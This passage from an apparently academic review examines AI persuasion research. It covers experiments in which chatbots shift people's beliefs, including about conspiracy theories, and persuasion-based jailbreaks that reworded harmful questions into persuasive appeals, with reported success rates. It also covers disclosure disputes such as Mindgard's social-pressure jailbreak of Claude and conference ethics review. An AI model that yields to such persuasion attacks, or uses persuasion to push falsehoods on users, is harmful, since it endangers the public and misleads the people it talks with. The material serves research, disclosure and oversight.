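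The choice of model to simulate the user also affects the result, even though the test doesn't measure whether the simulated user is persuaded. On the most harmful topics, GPT-4o refused 28% of the time when another GPT-4o played the user and 19% when Gemini did. Real users would push back in ways that neither model imitates.

The larger loss is that an attempt score says nothing about success. The conspiracy experiments show how much this matters, because they used the same kind of judge and also measured belief in real people. The score correctly picked out GPT-5.2, which rarely tried to promote a theory and did not succeed. Among the willing models it was nearly useless. Standard GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 both tried in 97% of conversations, but belief rose by about 12 points with one and 23 with the other. (The two models had different participants, which may account for some of the gap.)

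Kowal and colleagues reply, fairly, that a failed attempt can still be dangerous. An argument that doesn't persuade one person may raise doubts in another, and a model that is cheap to run can try it on millions. Knowing that a model will argue for murder is enough for its developer to decide whether something needs fixing, but somebody eventually has to measure real people's beliefs to estimate how many a propaganda campaign would sway.

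### Do laboratory effects carry into the world?

A persuasion experiment has its full effect on participants whether or not that effect occurs outside the laboratory, but its benefit depends on what researchers learn about everyone else. If the effect barely carries over, they have misled people to learn something of limited use.

The effects would probably be smaller in ordinary life. The political conversations in the AI Security Institute study lasted a median of 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues concede that it would be hard to hold people's attention for that long without paying them. They add that the reach of online messages varies far more than their persuasiveness, so a mediocre argument may matter more than an excellent one if many more people read it. The models' advantage over skilled humans also depended on sending long messages rapidly, which many online platforms do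 not allow.

The effects also faded. In September 2026 the team followed up with its participants. Among the 2,782 who rated their political attitudes again, typically ten months after the conversation, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The team detected no effect on donations after four and a half months.

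People may also keep a new belief to themselves. In the last of the conspiracy experiments, participants wrote mock social media posts and said how likely they would be to share them. The team did not let them publish anything, which kept the misinformation inside the study. The share who would post in favour of their theory fell by about 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it. It rose by only 8 or 9 points after they heard the case for it from Claude or Grok, and neither rise was quite statistically significant. If real behaviour follows the same pattern, a chatbot that spreads conspiracy theories will change people's minds more often than it changes what they post.

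But laboratory results could also underestimate how persuasive models are in real use. Real targets would not know, as Costello's participants did, that some of the information might be false. Someone running a scam can pick out susceptible people and contact them every day, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Even an effect that mostly fades within months could decide an election held the following week. People may also be more open to persuasion by a chatbot they have confided in for a year than by one they used in a survey.

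Results do not transfer reliably even between experiments. Akbulut and colleagues found that the model was most effective in the finance study and least effective in the health study, and that participants in India usually responded differently from those in Britain and the United States. The team warns against using results from one topic or country to predict those in another, and predicting what happens outside the laboratory is a bigger extrapolation.

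Persuasion experiments are safer for participants when the effects fade, but fading also weakens the claim that one conversation with a chatbot can do lasting damage. A team has to give the same account of the effect when it describes the risk to its participants and when it describes the importance of the work. For ordinary political opinions, the risk is low even if the effects last, and there is a reasonable case for large studies with consent and a proper correction. For violence, a low average effect is less reassuring. If a model could persuade one person in a thousand to commit violence, an experiment that exposed 2,000 people would be expected to persuade two, and a debriefing that worked on average might not work on them.

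## What do research groups publish, and what do they hold back?

Research groups usually publish the names of their persuasion techniques, their success rates and a few examples. They tend to hold back material that is ready to use, such as large collections of prompts and tools that write new ones. This is sensible, but teams often withhold prompts that other people could rebuild. Doing so may not stop an attacker, who can use a rebuilt set, but it does hinder scientists who need the original to check a result.

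### Five releases compared

The most recent example, *IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026), comes from India and Britain and tested persuasion-based attacks in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. A language model rewrote 300 harmful questions in six persuasive ways, which gave 1,800 English prompts, and the team translated these into the four languages to make another 7,200. Between 59% and 72% of the prompts succeeded on five open-weight models, depending on the Indian language.

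The table compares this team's decisions with those behind four earlier studies.

| Study | Public | Gated | Withheld | Told before publication | Reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024) | List of 40 techniques, results, redacted examples | Details of how the team trained its rewording tool | The tool and its code | Meta and OpenAI | To stop people rewording harmful requests easily |
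| Kao and colleagues (2025) | List of 23 techniques, analysis, outline of the prompt | Nothing mentioned | The exact prompt that generated the attacks | Nobody mentioned | The prompt could enable harmful uses |
| Meincke and colleagues (2026) | Results and sample prompts | Nothing mentioned in the public summary | Most of the detail in the models' compliant answers | Nobody mentioned in the public summary | None given in the public summary |
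| *ADVERSA* (2026) | Results and general framings | Nothing mentioned | The exact prompts | Nobody | Exact wording could give attackers practical help |
| Mondal and colleagues (2026) | Code, definitions, sample prompts and answers | The full prompt set | Nothing else mentioned | Nobody mentioned | To limit misuse |

Four of the five teams described a technique but restricted material that a reader could have used in an attack with little further work. The Wharton team behind the 2026 follow-up instead printed sample prompts and cut the models' answers to keep out harmful content.

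Mondal and colleagues also printed a sample prompt for each technique, so the restricted material differs from the released material mostly in quantity. Their six samples all concern the same question, while the full set covers 300 questions in ten categories. Someone looking for one particular answer is therefore much more likely to find a suitable prompt in the full set.

### Do the reasons support the decisions?

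Zeng and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was crucial to share their findings "in full", but they kept their rewording tool private. This is consistent if "findings" means the results and not the tool that produced them. Withholding the tool also fits their argument that most people find persuasion hard, since the tool would do the persuading for them. However, nobody outside the team can repeat the experiment with the same tool.

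The protection was also temporary. By 2026, Mondal and colleagues could do much the same job with a general-purpose commercial model and the taxonomy Zeng's team had published. Keeping the tool private may still have been right in 2024, since it delayed others somewhat, but it would achieve much less today.

Mondal and colleagues give two reassurances that undercut each other. They say that earlier papers had already documented both the persuasion strategies and the 300 questions, and they restrict the prompts that combine the two. The restriction would do little if combining them were trivial, but if it takes real work, the earlier publication of the strategies and questions isn't very reassuring. The restriction probably does help against people who would copy a prompt but wouldn't bother to generate one, and there may be many of them.

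The paper's ethical statement says that all the experiments used open-source models and that none targeted a live system, but the paper also reports a test on GPT-4o mini, a proprietary model, in which 46% of the attacks in one category succeeded. The statement does not mention telling OpenAI, which could have acted on that result.

Kao and colleagues considered their biggest ethical risk to be the prompt that generated their attacks on agency press releases. They described its components in general terms and presented the attacks as a resource for agencies and researchers. Teams usually do the opposite, describing their method and withholding the output, but this choice is defensible because each attack concerns one old press release, while the prompt would work on any organisation's new releases. However, the outline they published is informative enough that a capable writer could probably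 produce a similar prompt from it.

The paper does not explain how to get the dataset. The paper carries the American defence department's marking for documents that anyone may distribute, but nothing in it indicates that the marking also covers the attacks. For now, it is hard to judge how useful the dataset is to the agencies it was meant to help.

The Wharton group could best defend publishing its exact prompts by pointing to its choice of requests, since the models often complied with them even without persuasion. That the tactics are common knowledge justifies naming them, but it is a weaker reason for printing the exact prompts, given how much the incidental wording mattered.

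### Who gets through the gate?

Gated release is a compromise between publishing and withholding, and its value depends on who controls access. Zeng and colleagues and Mondal and colleagues reserve their restricted material for "certified researchers", but neither group explains in its ethics statement who certifies them or what an applicant has to show. There is no recognised licence for studying jailbreaks, so each group presumably decides for itself.

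A team could ask for a university address, which is easy to check, but that would shut out independent researchers and many people who build models. It could judge each applicant's purpose instead, which takes time and favours people it already knows. Either way, somebody has to keep answering requests for years after publication, when the students who did the work may have left.

A gate also leaks more as it admits more people. Suppose that each approved researcher has a 1% chance of letting the material escape, through carelessness or otherwise. With ten researchers, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%, and with 50 it is

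1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%.

The 1% figure is invented, but it illustrates a real problem. Access controls are most secure when they admit too few people to be very useful. They therefore suit material that a few specialists need and that outsiders could not easily recreate. They are a poor fit for a prompt set that outsiders could regenerate with a commercial model.

### How coordinated disclosure works

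Withholding material keeps it from readers, but the developer still has to know about the weakness to fix the model. Computer security has a long-established procedure for reporting flaws, called coordinated disclosure. A researcher reports a flaw privately, with enough detail for the vendor to reproduce it. The researcher then keeps the details confidential for a limited period, known as an embargo, while the vendor writes and distributes a fix. After that, the details become public.

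The embargo protects users from attackers, and its end date puts pressure on vendors that would rather do nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that embargoes traditionally lasted a few months, during which researchers could still warn other affected companies privately. Since 1988, the American body CERT/CC has handled cases that involve several vendors. It receives the report, arranges fixes with each company and coordinates publication, so no single vendor can suppress the finding.

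Fixes can be slow even in software. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public tally of flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source programs and people have then reviewed. By 2 November 2026, the company had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629 of the flaws, or about one in eight. Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without saying so, and others may have only just heard about theirs. Still, the usual contrast between software that vendors can patch and models that they can't is too simple. The difference is that people know what a software patch would be, even when nobody has written one.

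### A weakness with no single patch

Susceptibility to persuasion comes in degrees, so it is hard to say when a developer has fixed it. If an appeal raises compliance by 16 points and retraining cuts that to 8, a researcher under embargo could reasonably consider the weakness half fixed or still open. A fix may also not last, as when Gemini's willingness to argue for extreme positions returned in the next generation.

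Checking a report is also harder, because a jailbreak may succeed only some of the time, whereas a software flaw that works once will usually work again under the same conditions. If a persuasive prompt works in 3% of attempts, the developer would need 99 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Somebody who saw five refusals in five attempts might close the report. Repairs are hard to confirm for the same reason. If retraining cut the success rate to 1%, the developer would still see 99 refusals in a row more than a third of the time, and could easily conclude that the problem was gone.

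Meincke and colleagues found the weakness in models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and they call it "sociological, not technical". An embargo that ended when the first developer had a fix would leave the other two exposed, but an embargo that lasted until every developer had one might never end. Fixes also don't reach copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

AI developers recognised early that they would have to share such findings. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for a process for developers to tell one another about significant risks and how to reduce them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use the agreement heavily and publish how much they do so.

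Google has argued that formal disclosure programmes are unsuitable for jailbreaks because fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree. They say companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods can block a whole class of attacks using only a few examples. Both have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper has spent years finding jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers.

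Delaying publication is probably right for a finished attack, such as a single prompt that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. A developer can train a filter to recognise that prompt and its close variants, and a delay of a few weeks may prevent real harm. Google's argument is stronger for a general tendency to defer to authority, because no filter can block every appeal to an expert without also blocking honest users who mention one. A team that has found both could give the working prompts to developers under an embargo and publish the general result without waiting for a fix.

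Reporting either kind is harder than it should be. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from the programmes through which they accept security reports. OpenAI and Anthropic accept some through reward programmes, but participants must sign agreements that restrict what they can say afterwards, even about problems the company has already fixed. It is unclear whether those agreements let a researcher warn a second company whose models have the same weakness. These restrictions remove the two features that made coordinated disclosure work in software, an end date for secrecy and the freedom to tell everyone affected.

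Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks that involve hacking is closer to the original approach. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can publish it once they and Anthropic have agreed on timing. Researchers may also report the same jailbreak to other companies.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further and set up an independent clearing house, modelled on CERT/CC, to accept reports, grade their severity, notify every affected developer at once and set a limited embargo. Researchers from six American universities took a first step in July 2026 by releasing FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. A clearing house would solve the problem of multiple vendors and might settle arguments about severity. It would still need to decide what counts as a fix for a model's tendency, which may be the hardest part of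 its job when the flaw involves persuasion.

### Mindgard and Anthropic

A dispute in the spring of 2026 shows how the process can break down before anyone reaches these questions. Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, used social pressure to get forbidden material from Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the timeline in Mindgard's *Claude eagerly offers instructions to make explosives used in terrorist attacks*, the company found the weakness on 7 February and emailed Anthropic on 17 April. The reply, sent the same day, began, "It looks like you are writing in about a ban on your account", and linked to an appeals form.

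Mindgard answered that it was reporting a safety problem and asked Anthropic to pass the message to the right team. It wrote again on 22 April to say it would publish, and did so on 5 May. Hart writes in *Researchers gaslit Claude into giving instructions to build explosives*, a report for The Verge, that Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told Hart that the company had heard nothing further as of that morning.

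Almost everything known about the correspondence comes from Mindgard, and its two accounts don't quite agree. Mindgard's *Ten of ten AI chatbots give school shooting planning advice*, published a day later, says that the company followed up with Anthropic five more times over two weeks, but the timeline in the same post lists two follow-ups. The other three may have seemed too minor to list. Mindgard sells security testing, so it gains from publicity about weaknesses in well-known models.

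Anthropic's documents help explain how a report could go astray. Mindgard told Anthropic that it was following the instructions on the company's responsible disclosure page. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers technical flaws in the company's websites, applications and other information systems, and a model's susceptibility to flattery doesn't clearly fall into that category. But another Anthropic document lists the address Mindgard used as the place to report jailbreaks. If Mindgard's account is accurate, it wrote to the right address and Anthropic mishandled the message.

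The process was no better outside Anthropic. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, evidence of a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of requests. He used the address the company gives for problems with its models. He and Gleave say he received only an automated response.

Mindgard's timing is harder to defend. It waited 69 days to report the weakness and then gave Anthropic 18 days before publishing, much less than the few months traditional in computer security. In its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Mindgard promises to prioritise giving the affected organisation a chance to fix a problem, while balancing this against timely publication. It also acknowledges in its report on Claude that developers cannot patch AI systems as reliably as ordinary software bugs, so it can hardly have expected a complete fix in 18 days.

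Anthropic's silence weakened the case for an embargo, which is meant to give a vendor time to work on a fix, because Mindgard had no sign that anyone was working on one. By then Anthropic had replaced Sonnet 4.5 as Claude's default model, which may have reduced the danger to users, though a newer model can have the same weaknesses. On balance, Mindgard had good reason to announce that the weakness existed and that nobody had dealt with its report. A vendor's silence is a much weaker reason to publish the details of an attack, since those help attackers whether or not the vendor replies.

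A quick reply may not resolve much either. Mindgard contacted Snap, the company behind Snapchat, about its chatbot on 29 April and had a reply the next day. Snap's security team conceded that the behaviour "may not be ideal" but found no direct security threat to users or its own systems, and closed the report. Mindgard disagreed with the decision but said the process had worked, because Snap had read the report and explained its reasoning.

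That is a modest standard, and the chatbot's weakness remained. Snap seems to have judged the report as it would a software flaw, by whether an attacker could break into something. A chatbot can break its own rules without allowing that. Vendors do seem to act on many of Mindgard's reports. According to *Disclosures*, the company's running tally, they have accepted 132 of 156 and fixed 98. But the tally includes ordinary software flaws in AI tools, for which "fixed" has a clear meaning, and these may account for much of the success.

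### What withholding costs

When a team withholds prompts that others could regenerate, it hinders attackers only slightly but makes replication much harder. A second team can write its own appeals to authority, but small changes of wording can matter more than the technique. If the new prompts fail, nobody can tell whether the original result was wrong or the new wording was worse.

*IndicSafeEval* includes figures that let readers check its automated scoring. Mondal and colleagues had a language model score the answers, and compared its scores with human ratings on 100 randomly chosen answers in each language. The model counted 73% of these answers as successful attacks and the human raters counted 67%, so the automated scores are probably somewhat too high.

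The same check also has a larger, unexplained discrepancy with the main experiment. In the main experiment, the attacks succeeded 72% of the time in Hindi and 66% in Bengali. In the checked sample, the automated scores were 54% for Hindi and 88% for Bengali, which reverses the order of the two languages. Random samples of 100 would almost never differ this much from the full results. There may be a simple explanation, such as a different mix of models in the sample, but an outsider would need the prompts and the answers to find it. The discrepancy matters because one of the paper's main claims is that vulnerability differs between languages.

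The problem gets worse as developers retire models. Once the original model is gone, researchers can only learn whether its successors have improved by giving them the same test. If the prompts are private, only the original team can do this, and it may have moved on to other work. Publishing the prompts, however, lets developers train their models to refuse those exact prompts and score well without becoming any harder to persuade. A private set that a team keeps running on new models would show the trend more accurately than a public set or an abandoned one.

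Withholding also leaves some defenders worse off than others. Zeng's team needed its attack prompts to train the summariser. Large developers can produce such data themselves and may exchange it through the Frontier Model Forum. Smaller developers have fewer people to produce it and may have nobody to exchange it with. *IndicSafeEval* tested a model from Sarvam AI, an Indian developer that could clearly use thousands of attacks in Hindi and Punjabi, but the authors decide whether its engineers count as "certified researchers".

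Some of the drawbacks of withholding prompts are avoidable. A team can publish the score for every prompt without the text, which lets others check the statistics and look for odd patterns across languages or subjects. It can publish its scoring instructions so that others can apply the same standard to their own prompts. It can also offer to run its private prompts on anyone's model and report the results, which would give a small developer a proper test without handing over the attacks. An independent group would still have to see the original prompts occasionally, because a team can repeat its mistakes when it checks its own work.

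## What do ethics boards and conferences review?

Ethics boards review research on people before it starts, and conferences review papers after the research is finished. Neither suits a study that tests only a model but could produce dangerous answers. Such a study usually doesn't need a board's approval, and the model has already written the answers by the time a conference reviewer reads the paper.

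### Who counts as a human subject

In the United States, the main rules for research on people are federal regulations called the Common Rule. They define a human subject, in the wording reproduced in Stanford's *Human Subject*, as a living individual about whom an investigator either

- obtains information or biological samples by intervening or interacting with that person, and then studies them, or
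- obtains, uses, studies or generates private information or samples that identify that person.

The work also has to count as research, which the regulations quoted by Marshall University define as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge.

Trying to talk a model out of its refusals can easily count as research in this sense, but a model is not a living individual, so the definition gives a board no reason to review the study. This is true whether the researchers ask the model for an insult or for instructions for a weapon.

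The words "about whom" also exclude some people who may need protection. A person paid to score a model's answers could read far worse material than most participants in persuasion experiments do. But if the team records only whether each answer is harmful, it collects information about the answers, not the scorer. The scorer would become a human subject if the team studied how the reading affected them. A study of a model could also need board review if it uses real users' conversations that identify those users.

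Whether a study must undergo ethics review also depends on who funds it. According to the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, the Common Rule applies to research conducted or sponsored by a federal agency that has adopted the rule. Many universities review all their research on people anyway. A company that tests persuasion with its own money may not be required to have the work reviewed, although it can set up a committee voluntarily, as Google DeepMind did.

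A board that does review a study concentrates on the participants. Under the Common Rule, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. A board could therefore approve an experiment because its volunteers are safe, without considering what a propagandist might learn from the results.

Britain has no single regulation like this for research on persuasion. Universities run their own ethics committees and largely decide which projects need review, so a committee could ask to see a study that has no participants. In many other countries, researchers have no board to consult. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues) gives this as one reason for the growth of ethics review at security conferences.

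### The Menlo Report

Computer security researchers met this problem long before chatbots. Around 2009 they were arguing about whether they could infiltrate botnets, networks of computers that criminals have taken over. A careless experiment could hurt the computers' owners even if nobody was studying them. The debate led to the Menlo Report of 2012, which sets out four principles for research on information technology:

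- *Respect for persons*: let people decide for themselves whether to take part, normally through informed consent.
- *Beneficence*: reduce the likely harms and weigh what remains against the benefits.
- *Justice*: share the burdens and benefits of research fairly.
- *Respect for law and public interest*: obey the law, and be open and accountable about the work.

The first three principles come from the Belmont Report of 1979, which also underlies the Common Rule. These principles can conflict in a persuasion study. An experiment that misleads a few hundred volunteers might satisfy beneficence, because its results could protect millions of people, but violate respect for persons if the volunteers never agreed to any deception.

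Conferences were slow to adopt the report. Hantke and colleagues found that none of the four leading security conferences mentioned it in a call for papers until 2022. Their interviewees thought the report was not very "actionable" and too concerned with the problems of its time.

A scandal in 2021 had more effect. IEEE S&P, one of the four, accepted a paper for which researchers had deliberately submitted flawed code to Linux without its maintainers' consent. After the public outcry, IEEE S&P and USENIX Security, also one of the four, set up ethics committees in 2022.

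### What conferences ask of authors

For its August 2026 conference, USENIX required every paper to include an ethics appendix of up to one page. Authors also had to attest that they believed both their research and their plans for after publication were ethical.

The appendix normally contained a stakeholder analysis, which listed everyone the work might affect, including companies, society at large and the research team. For each group, the authors described the effects of doing the research and, separately, of publishing it. Violating people's rights counted as harm even if nobody suffered a tangible loss. The authors then described what they had done to reduce the harms, which ones remained, and why they had decided to go ahead with the research and the publication. USENIX reminded them that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do the research, or to finish it and not publish.

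USENIX did not let authors rely on the common defence that an earlier paper had used the same method, because the method's benefits may have shrunk since then. Approval from an ethics board, another common defence, was not enough either, since boards are not expected to know security research well. USENIX expected authors to tell the responsible company about a weakness as soon as they found it. Reviewers could reject a paper whose authors had neither done so nor given a convincing reason for waiting.

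The organisers have since relaxed the main requirement. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), issued in July for the 2027 conference, strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one. The organisers expect established methods to need little analysis, and want authors and reviewers to focus on new or substantial risks. Reviewers still assess the ethics of every submission and can ask authors for more information. The chairs and programme committee can reject a paper on ethical grounds, as before.

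NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, uses a compulsory checklist. In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that answering "no" to a question is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that they should reward authors for being open about possible harms. Its ethics code includes several rules that apply to persuasion research:

- Authors must follow their institution's procedures if people interact with the researchers or with a technical system, such as a chatbot. If there is no formal procedure, an informal review by peers will do.
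- Participants and paid workers must receive at least the local minimum wage.
- Authors should discuss whether others could use their approach for harmful deception, such as fraud, or to influence politics by impersonating public figures.
- Authors who expose a security weakness should follow the system owner's disclosure procedure.

The disclosure rule may not help much with jailbreaks, since several developers exclude them from their reporting programmes.

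At NeurIPS, reviewers and area chairs, who oversee groups of papers, can flag a submission for ethics review. The ethics reviewers comment and recommend changes, and the authors can respond. Only the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, and they reserve this for extreme cases. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) asked ethics reviewers to take up to five papers each, with the main round lasting from 6 to 20 July. It also said that authors whose papers had been rejected on ethical grounds in the past had received substantial guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

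The conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which specialise in language technology, share a reviewing system called ACL Rolling Review (ARR). Authors complete a checklist based largely on an earlier one from NeurIPS, and discuss their work's limitations and possible effects on society. The *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* allow reviewers and the editors who manage them to flag a paper for ethics review, but require them to justify the flag.

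ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that the conferences now publish the completed ACL checklist with each accepted paper, and that incorrect or misleading answers can get a submission rejected without a full review. Publishing the checklist lets readers compare the authors' answers with what the paper reports.

### Do the rules separate techniques from harmful content?

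None of these conferences explicitly distinguishes persuasion techniques from harmful content. Their rules mostly concern the possible consequences of research, which could come from either. A reviewer who wants to treat an appeal to authority more leniently than a dangerous answer would have to argue that the appeal adds less risk.

USENIX's rules on sharing data and code come closest to drawing a relevant distinction, and they focus more on techniques. Authors normally must share whatever reviewers need to check their results, but they can withhold material to stop people from using "adversarial methods" before defences are in place. A working set of persuasive prompts could qualify for this exception. The exception makes less sense for the general idea of flattering a model, since no defence is likely to make that idea obsolete.

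The rules also require teams to justify withholding their prompts, but not publishing them. For 2027, USENIX asks authors to submit their material to reviewers wherever possible, even if they don't intend to release it publicly. Reviewers could then check a team's prompts and scoring, although they would do so only once, before publication.

NeurIPS has two firmer rules, which apply whether a paper contains a technique or content. It does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it prohibits circulating work that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". Read literally, the second rule could cover almost any successful jailbreak on a criminal subject. Reviewers presumably read it more narrowly, since otherwise NeurIPS could hardly publish attacks on AI systems.

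### A stakeholder analysis in practice

*What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy et al., 2026), accepted for USENIX Security 2026, examines abusive text that people could read but automated moderation filters failed to catch. Its ethics appendix provides a thorough analysis, applying the four Menlo principles to six groups.

| Group | Effect of the research | Effect of publication | Precautions |
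|---|---|---|---|
| 370 participants | Read abusive text during a survey of 10 to 25 minutes | None | Consent, content warnings, freedom to leave, no more than ten abusive words in each text |
| The research team | Longer exposure to abusive text | None identified | Shared the reading and let members refuse any category |
| Users of online platforms | None | More abuse if attackers use the method, less if defences improve | Withheld tools ready to use against particular companies |
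| Human moderators | None | More abuse to read if attackers act before defenders | The same |
| Six companies that supply filters | Processed the team's test queries | Public exposure of weaknesses, and evidence for fixing them | Promised to notify the companies |
| Other researchers | None | New methods and data | Released material for checking the results |

The team concluded that the benefits of exposing the weakness substantially outweighed the participants' discomfort. It acknowledged that a strict view of people's rights might rule out exposing anybody to abuse, but replied that the participants had known what they were agreeing to. It also admitted that it had paid participants only their recruitment platform's minimum rate of $8 an hour and had offered them no mental health resources afterwards. The participants came from 31 countries, some of which probably have a minimum wage above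 $8, in which case the pay would have broken the NeurIPS rule.

Yang and colleagues' argument for rejecting a smaller group of participants is weaker. They said it would "concentrate rather than reduce" the total exposure, but that is true only if fewer people have to do the same total amount of reading. If each person had taken the same survey, 185 participants would have read half as much abuse in total, and the team would have lost some precision.

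The weakest part concerns disclosure. The team told none of the six companies before submitting the paper. It argued that no company could close this kind of weakness alone, and that a private report would be useless without the method described in the paper. But a shared weakness is a reason to tell all the companies, and the team could have sent each one a draft. USENIX suggests using an organisation that coordinates disclosure in such cases.

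The conference still accepted the paper. The reviewers may have found the argument convincing or decided that the failing did not justify rejection. A closer reading might have caught an inconsistency in the appendix, which gives the number of filters tested as thirteen in some places and ten in another.

### Harm to researchers who read the output

In Yang's study, the participants had far more formal protection than the researchers. An ethics board approved the survey as minimal risk, and each participant read a limited amount of abuse. The researchers wrote the test material and checked the responses, so they were exposed to abuse throughout the project. The board's review of human-subjects research would not normally cover them.

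USENIX tries to fill this gap by asking how a team looked after its own members. It mentions the psychological effects of reading hate speech and asks for evidence that the most junior people could make their own decisions. Yang and colleagues divided the reading among the team and let anyone refuse a category without giving a reason. Junior members could postpone the most distressing material, such as text about self-harm, without losing authorship credit.

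Those rules are sensible, but a student may find them hard to use, because the person who promises that refusing will have no consequences may also write the student's references. A contact outside the team would make refusing easier. So would a limit on reading time for everyone, because nobody would have to ask for it.

Persuasion studies can leave most of the scoring to a language model and so limit exposure more than Yang's could. Reading all 126,000 conversations in the Wharton follow-up at one a minute would have taken a person 2,100 hours, or about a year of full-time work. But some people still need to read the worst answers, because scoring errors matter most there.

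### Two invented projects

Suppose an American university team wants to test whether flattery makes a model insult its user. A second team at the same university wants a model to persuade volunteers that an invented historical event happened, and plans to correct the falsehood afterwards.

| Body | Flattering a model into an insult | Persuading volunteers of a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| US ethics board | Probably never sees it | Sees it before the team recruits anyone |
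| USENIX Security 2027 | Sees the finished paper and may find it out of scope | Sees the finished paper and considers the deception and the correction |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Sees the finished paper and its checklist | Also checks that the team followed its university's procedures |
| ACL venues | See the finished paper and its checklist | See the finished paper and its checklist |

At NeurIPS and the ACL venues, specialist ethics reviewers would see either paper only if somebody flagged it.

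The ethics board would have no reason to examine the first project unless the team also measured how people felt about the insults. Conference reviewers would probably ask whether the team had told the model's developer, but would find little else to worry about. They might even find the study too harmless. For 2026, USENIX wanted papers on machine learning security to describe a realistic attacker and a practical attack. This requirement was meant to keep papers relevant, but the simplest way for the team to meet it would be to test a more dangerous request.

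The second project clearly involves human subjects, because the team would interact with the volunteers and record their beliefs. The board could demand a clearer consent form or a better correction, refuse permission, or declare the study exempt from full review. One exemption in the Common Rule covers brief, harmless interventions with adults who agree to take part, and permits deception only if they agree beforehand to be misled. A false belief about an old battle might fit this exemption, but one about vaccines probably would not, since it could easily do lasting harm.

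The conference reviewers would read about the second project months after the volunteers had gone home. If the correction had failed, the reviewers could criticise the team or reject the paper, but they could not correct the volunteers' beliefs.

If the first team replaced the insult with instructions for a weapon, the study would be much more dangerous, but the ethics board would still have no human subject to protect. The team that wanted to mislead volunteers about an old battle would need permission or an exemption before starting, but the formal rules would not require the first team to show anyone its plans before the model wrote the instructions. Somebody at the university might still object, and a conference might later reject the paper.

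A company that funded either project itself and never published the results might not have to show them to any of these bodies.

### Are the rules applied consistently?

Hantke and colleagues read 99 calls for papers and 37 review forms from the four leading security conferences and interviewed 20 researchers, half of them senior. One interviewee had seen a paper rejected on ethical grounds at one of these conferences and accepted at another. This is a single anecdote, but such conflicts are likely because the conferences handle ethics differently. Three have an ethics committee, while CCS leaves ethics to the people in charge of each subject area. Half the interviewees also complained that individual conferences change their guidelines from year to year.

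Authors mention ethics more than they used to. In 2024, 22.3% of papers at the four conferences contained terms related to ethics, from 16.5% at CCS to 28.3% at USENIX Security. Such terms were largely absent into the late 2000s. But counting terms doesn't show whether a paper contains a careful analysis or only a passing mention of an ethics board.

Compulsory statements have the same weakness. When USENIX first required them in 2025, it rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first round, primarily because the ethics section was missing. The rejections show that many authors had overlooked a new rule, but they are little evidence of how many had done anything unethical. Two junior interviewees admitted copying wording from other papers or using language models to write their statements. A senior interviewee feared that strict enforcement would encourage minimal effort, much as complicated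 password rules led people to reuse their passwords.

More than half of the interviewees nevertheless said that writing about ethics helped them think about their research. One had thought about ethics more for USENIX in 2025 than for any other conference. A compulsory statement can help some authors and be a formality for others. The interviews can't show which is more common, and people who volunteer to talk about research ethics probably take it more seriously than most.

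A better way to test consistency would be to give the same papers to several ethics committees and compare their decisions. Hantke and colleagues did not do this, but they suggest that conferences publish anonymised accounts of the papers they reject on ethical grounds. Authors could then see where the limits are, and outsiders could check whether committees treat similar cases alike.

### Proposals for better review

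Hantke and colleagues recommend keeping ethics statements compulsory, with clearly defined exceptions, and creating a body to coordinate policy across conferences. USENIX, by contrast, has made the statement optional. This saves work for authors whose research carries little risk, but it relies on other authors recognising that their research is riskier. One interviewee said the most serious problems arise in papers whose authors don't realise that ethics applies to their work. Those authors are also the most likely to leave out an optional statement.

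The interviewees rated several other proposals from 1 to 5. Adding outside ethics experts to the committees and providing teaching material for particular research methods scored highest, averaging 4.6 each. A single committee for all four conferences averaged 4.0. A badge for papers with outstanding ethics discussions averaged 2.45, partly because interviewees doubted that anyone could award it fairly. These scores probably overstate support for expensive ideas, because the researchers told interviewees to ignore feasibility.

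Another suggestion was to check a random sample of unflagged papers, since reviewers who concentrate on technical questions can miss ethical ones. A committee that checked 5% of these papers would expect to find only 5% of the missed problems, but it would learn roughly how many problems reviewers were missing, which conferences currently have no good way of knowing.

None of these changes would do much about timing, because conferences let authors post their papers online before or during review, so a dangerous set of prompts may be public before an ethics reviewer sees it. Attackers can also use a working prompt from a paper that the top conferences rejected, wherever it is published. Some interviewees thought that such papers have little influence when they appear elsewhere, which may be true of their influence on academic careers.

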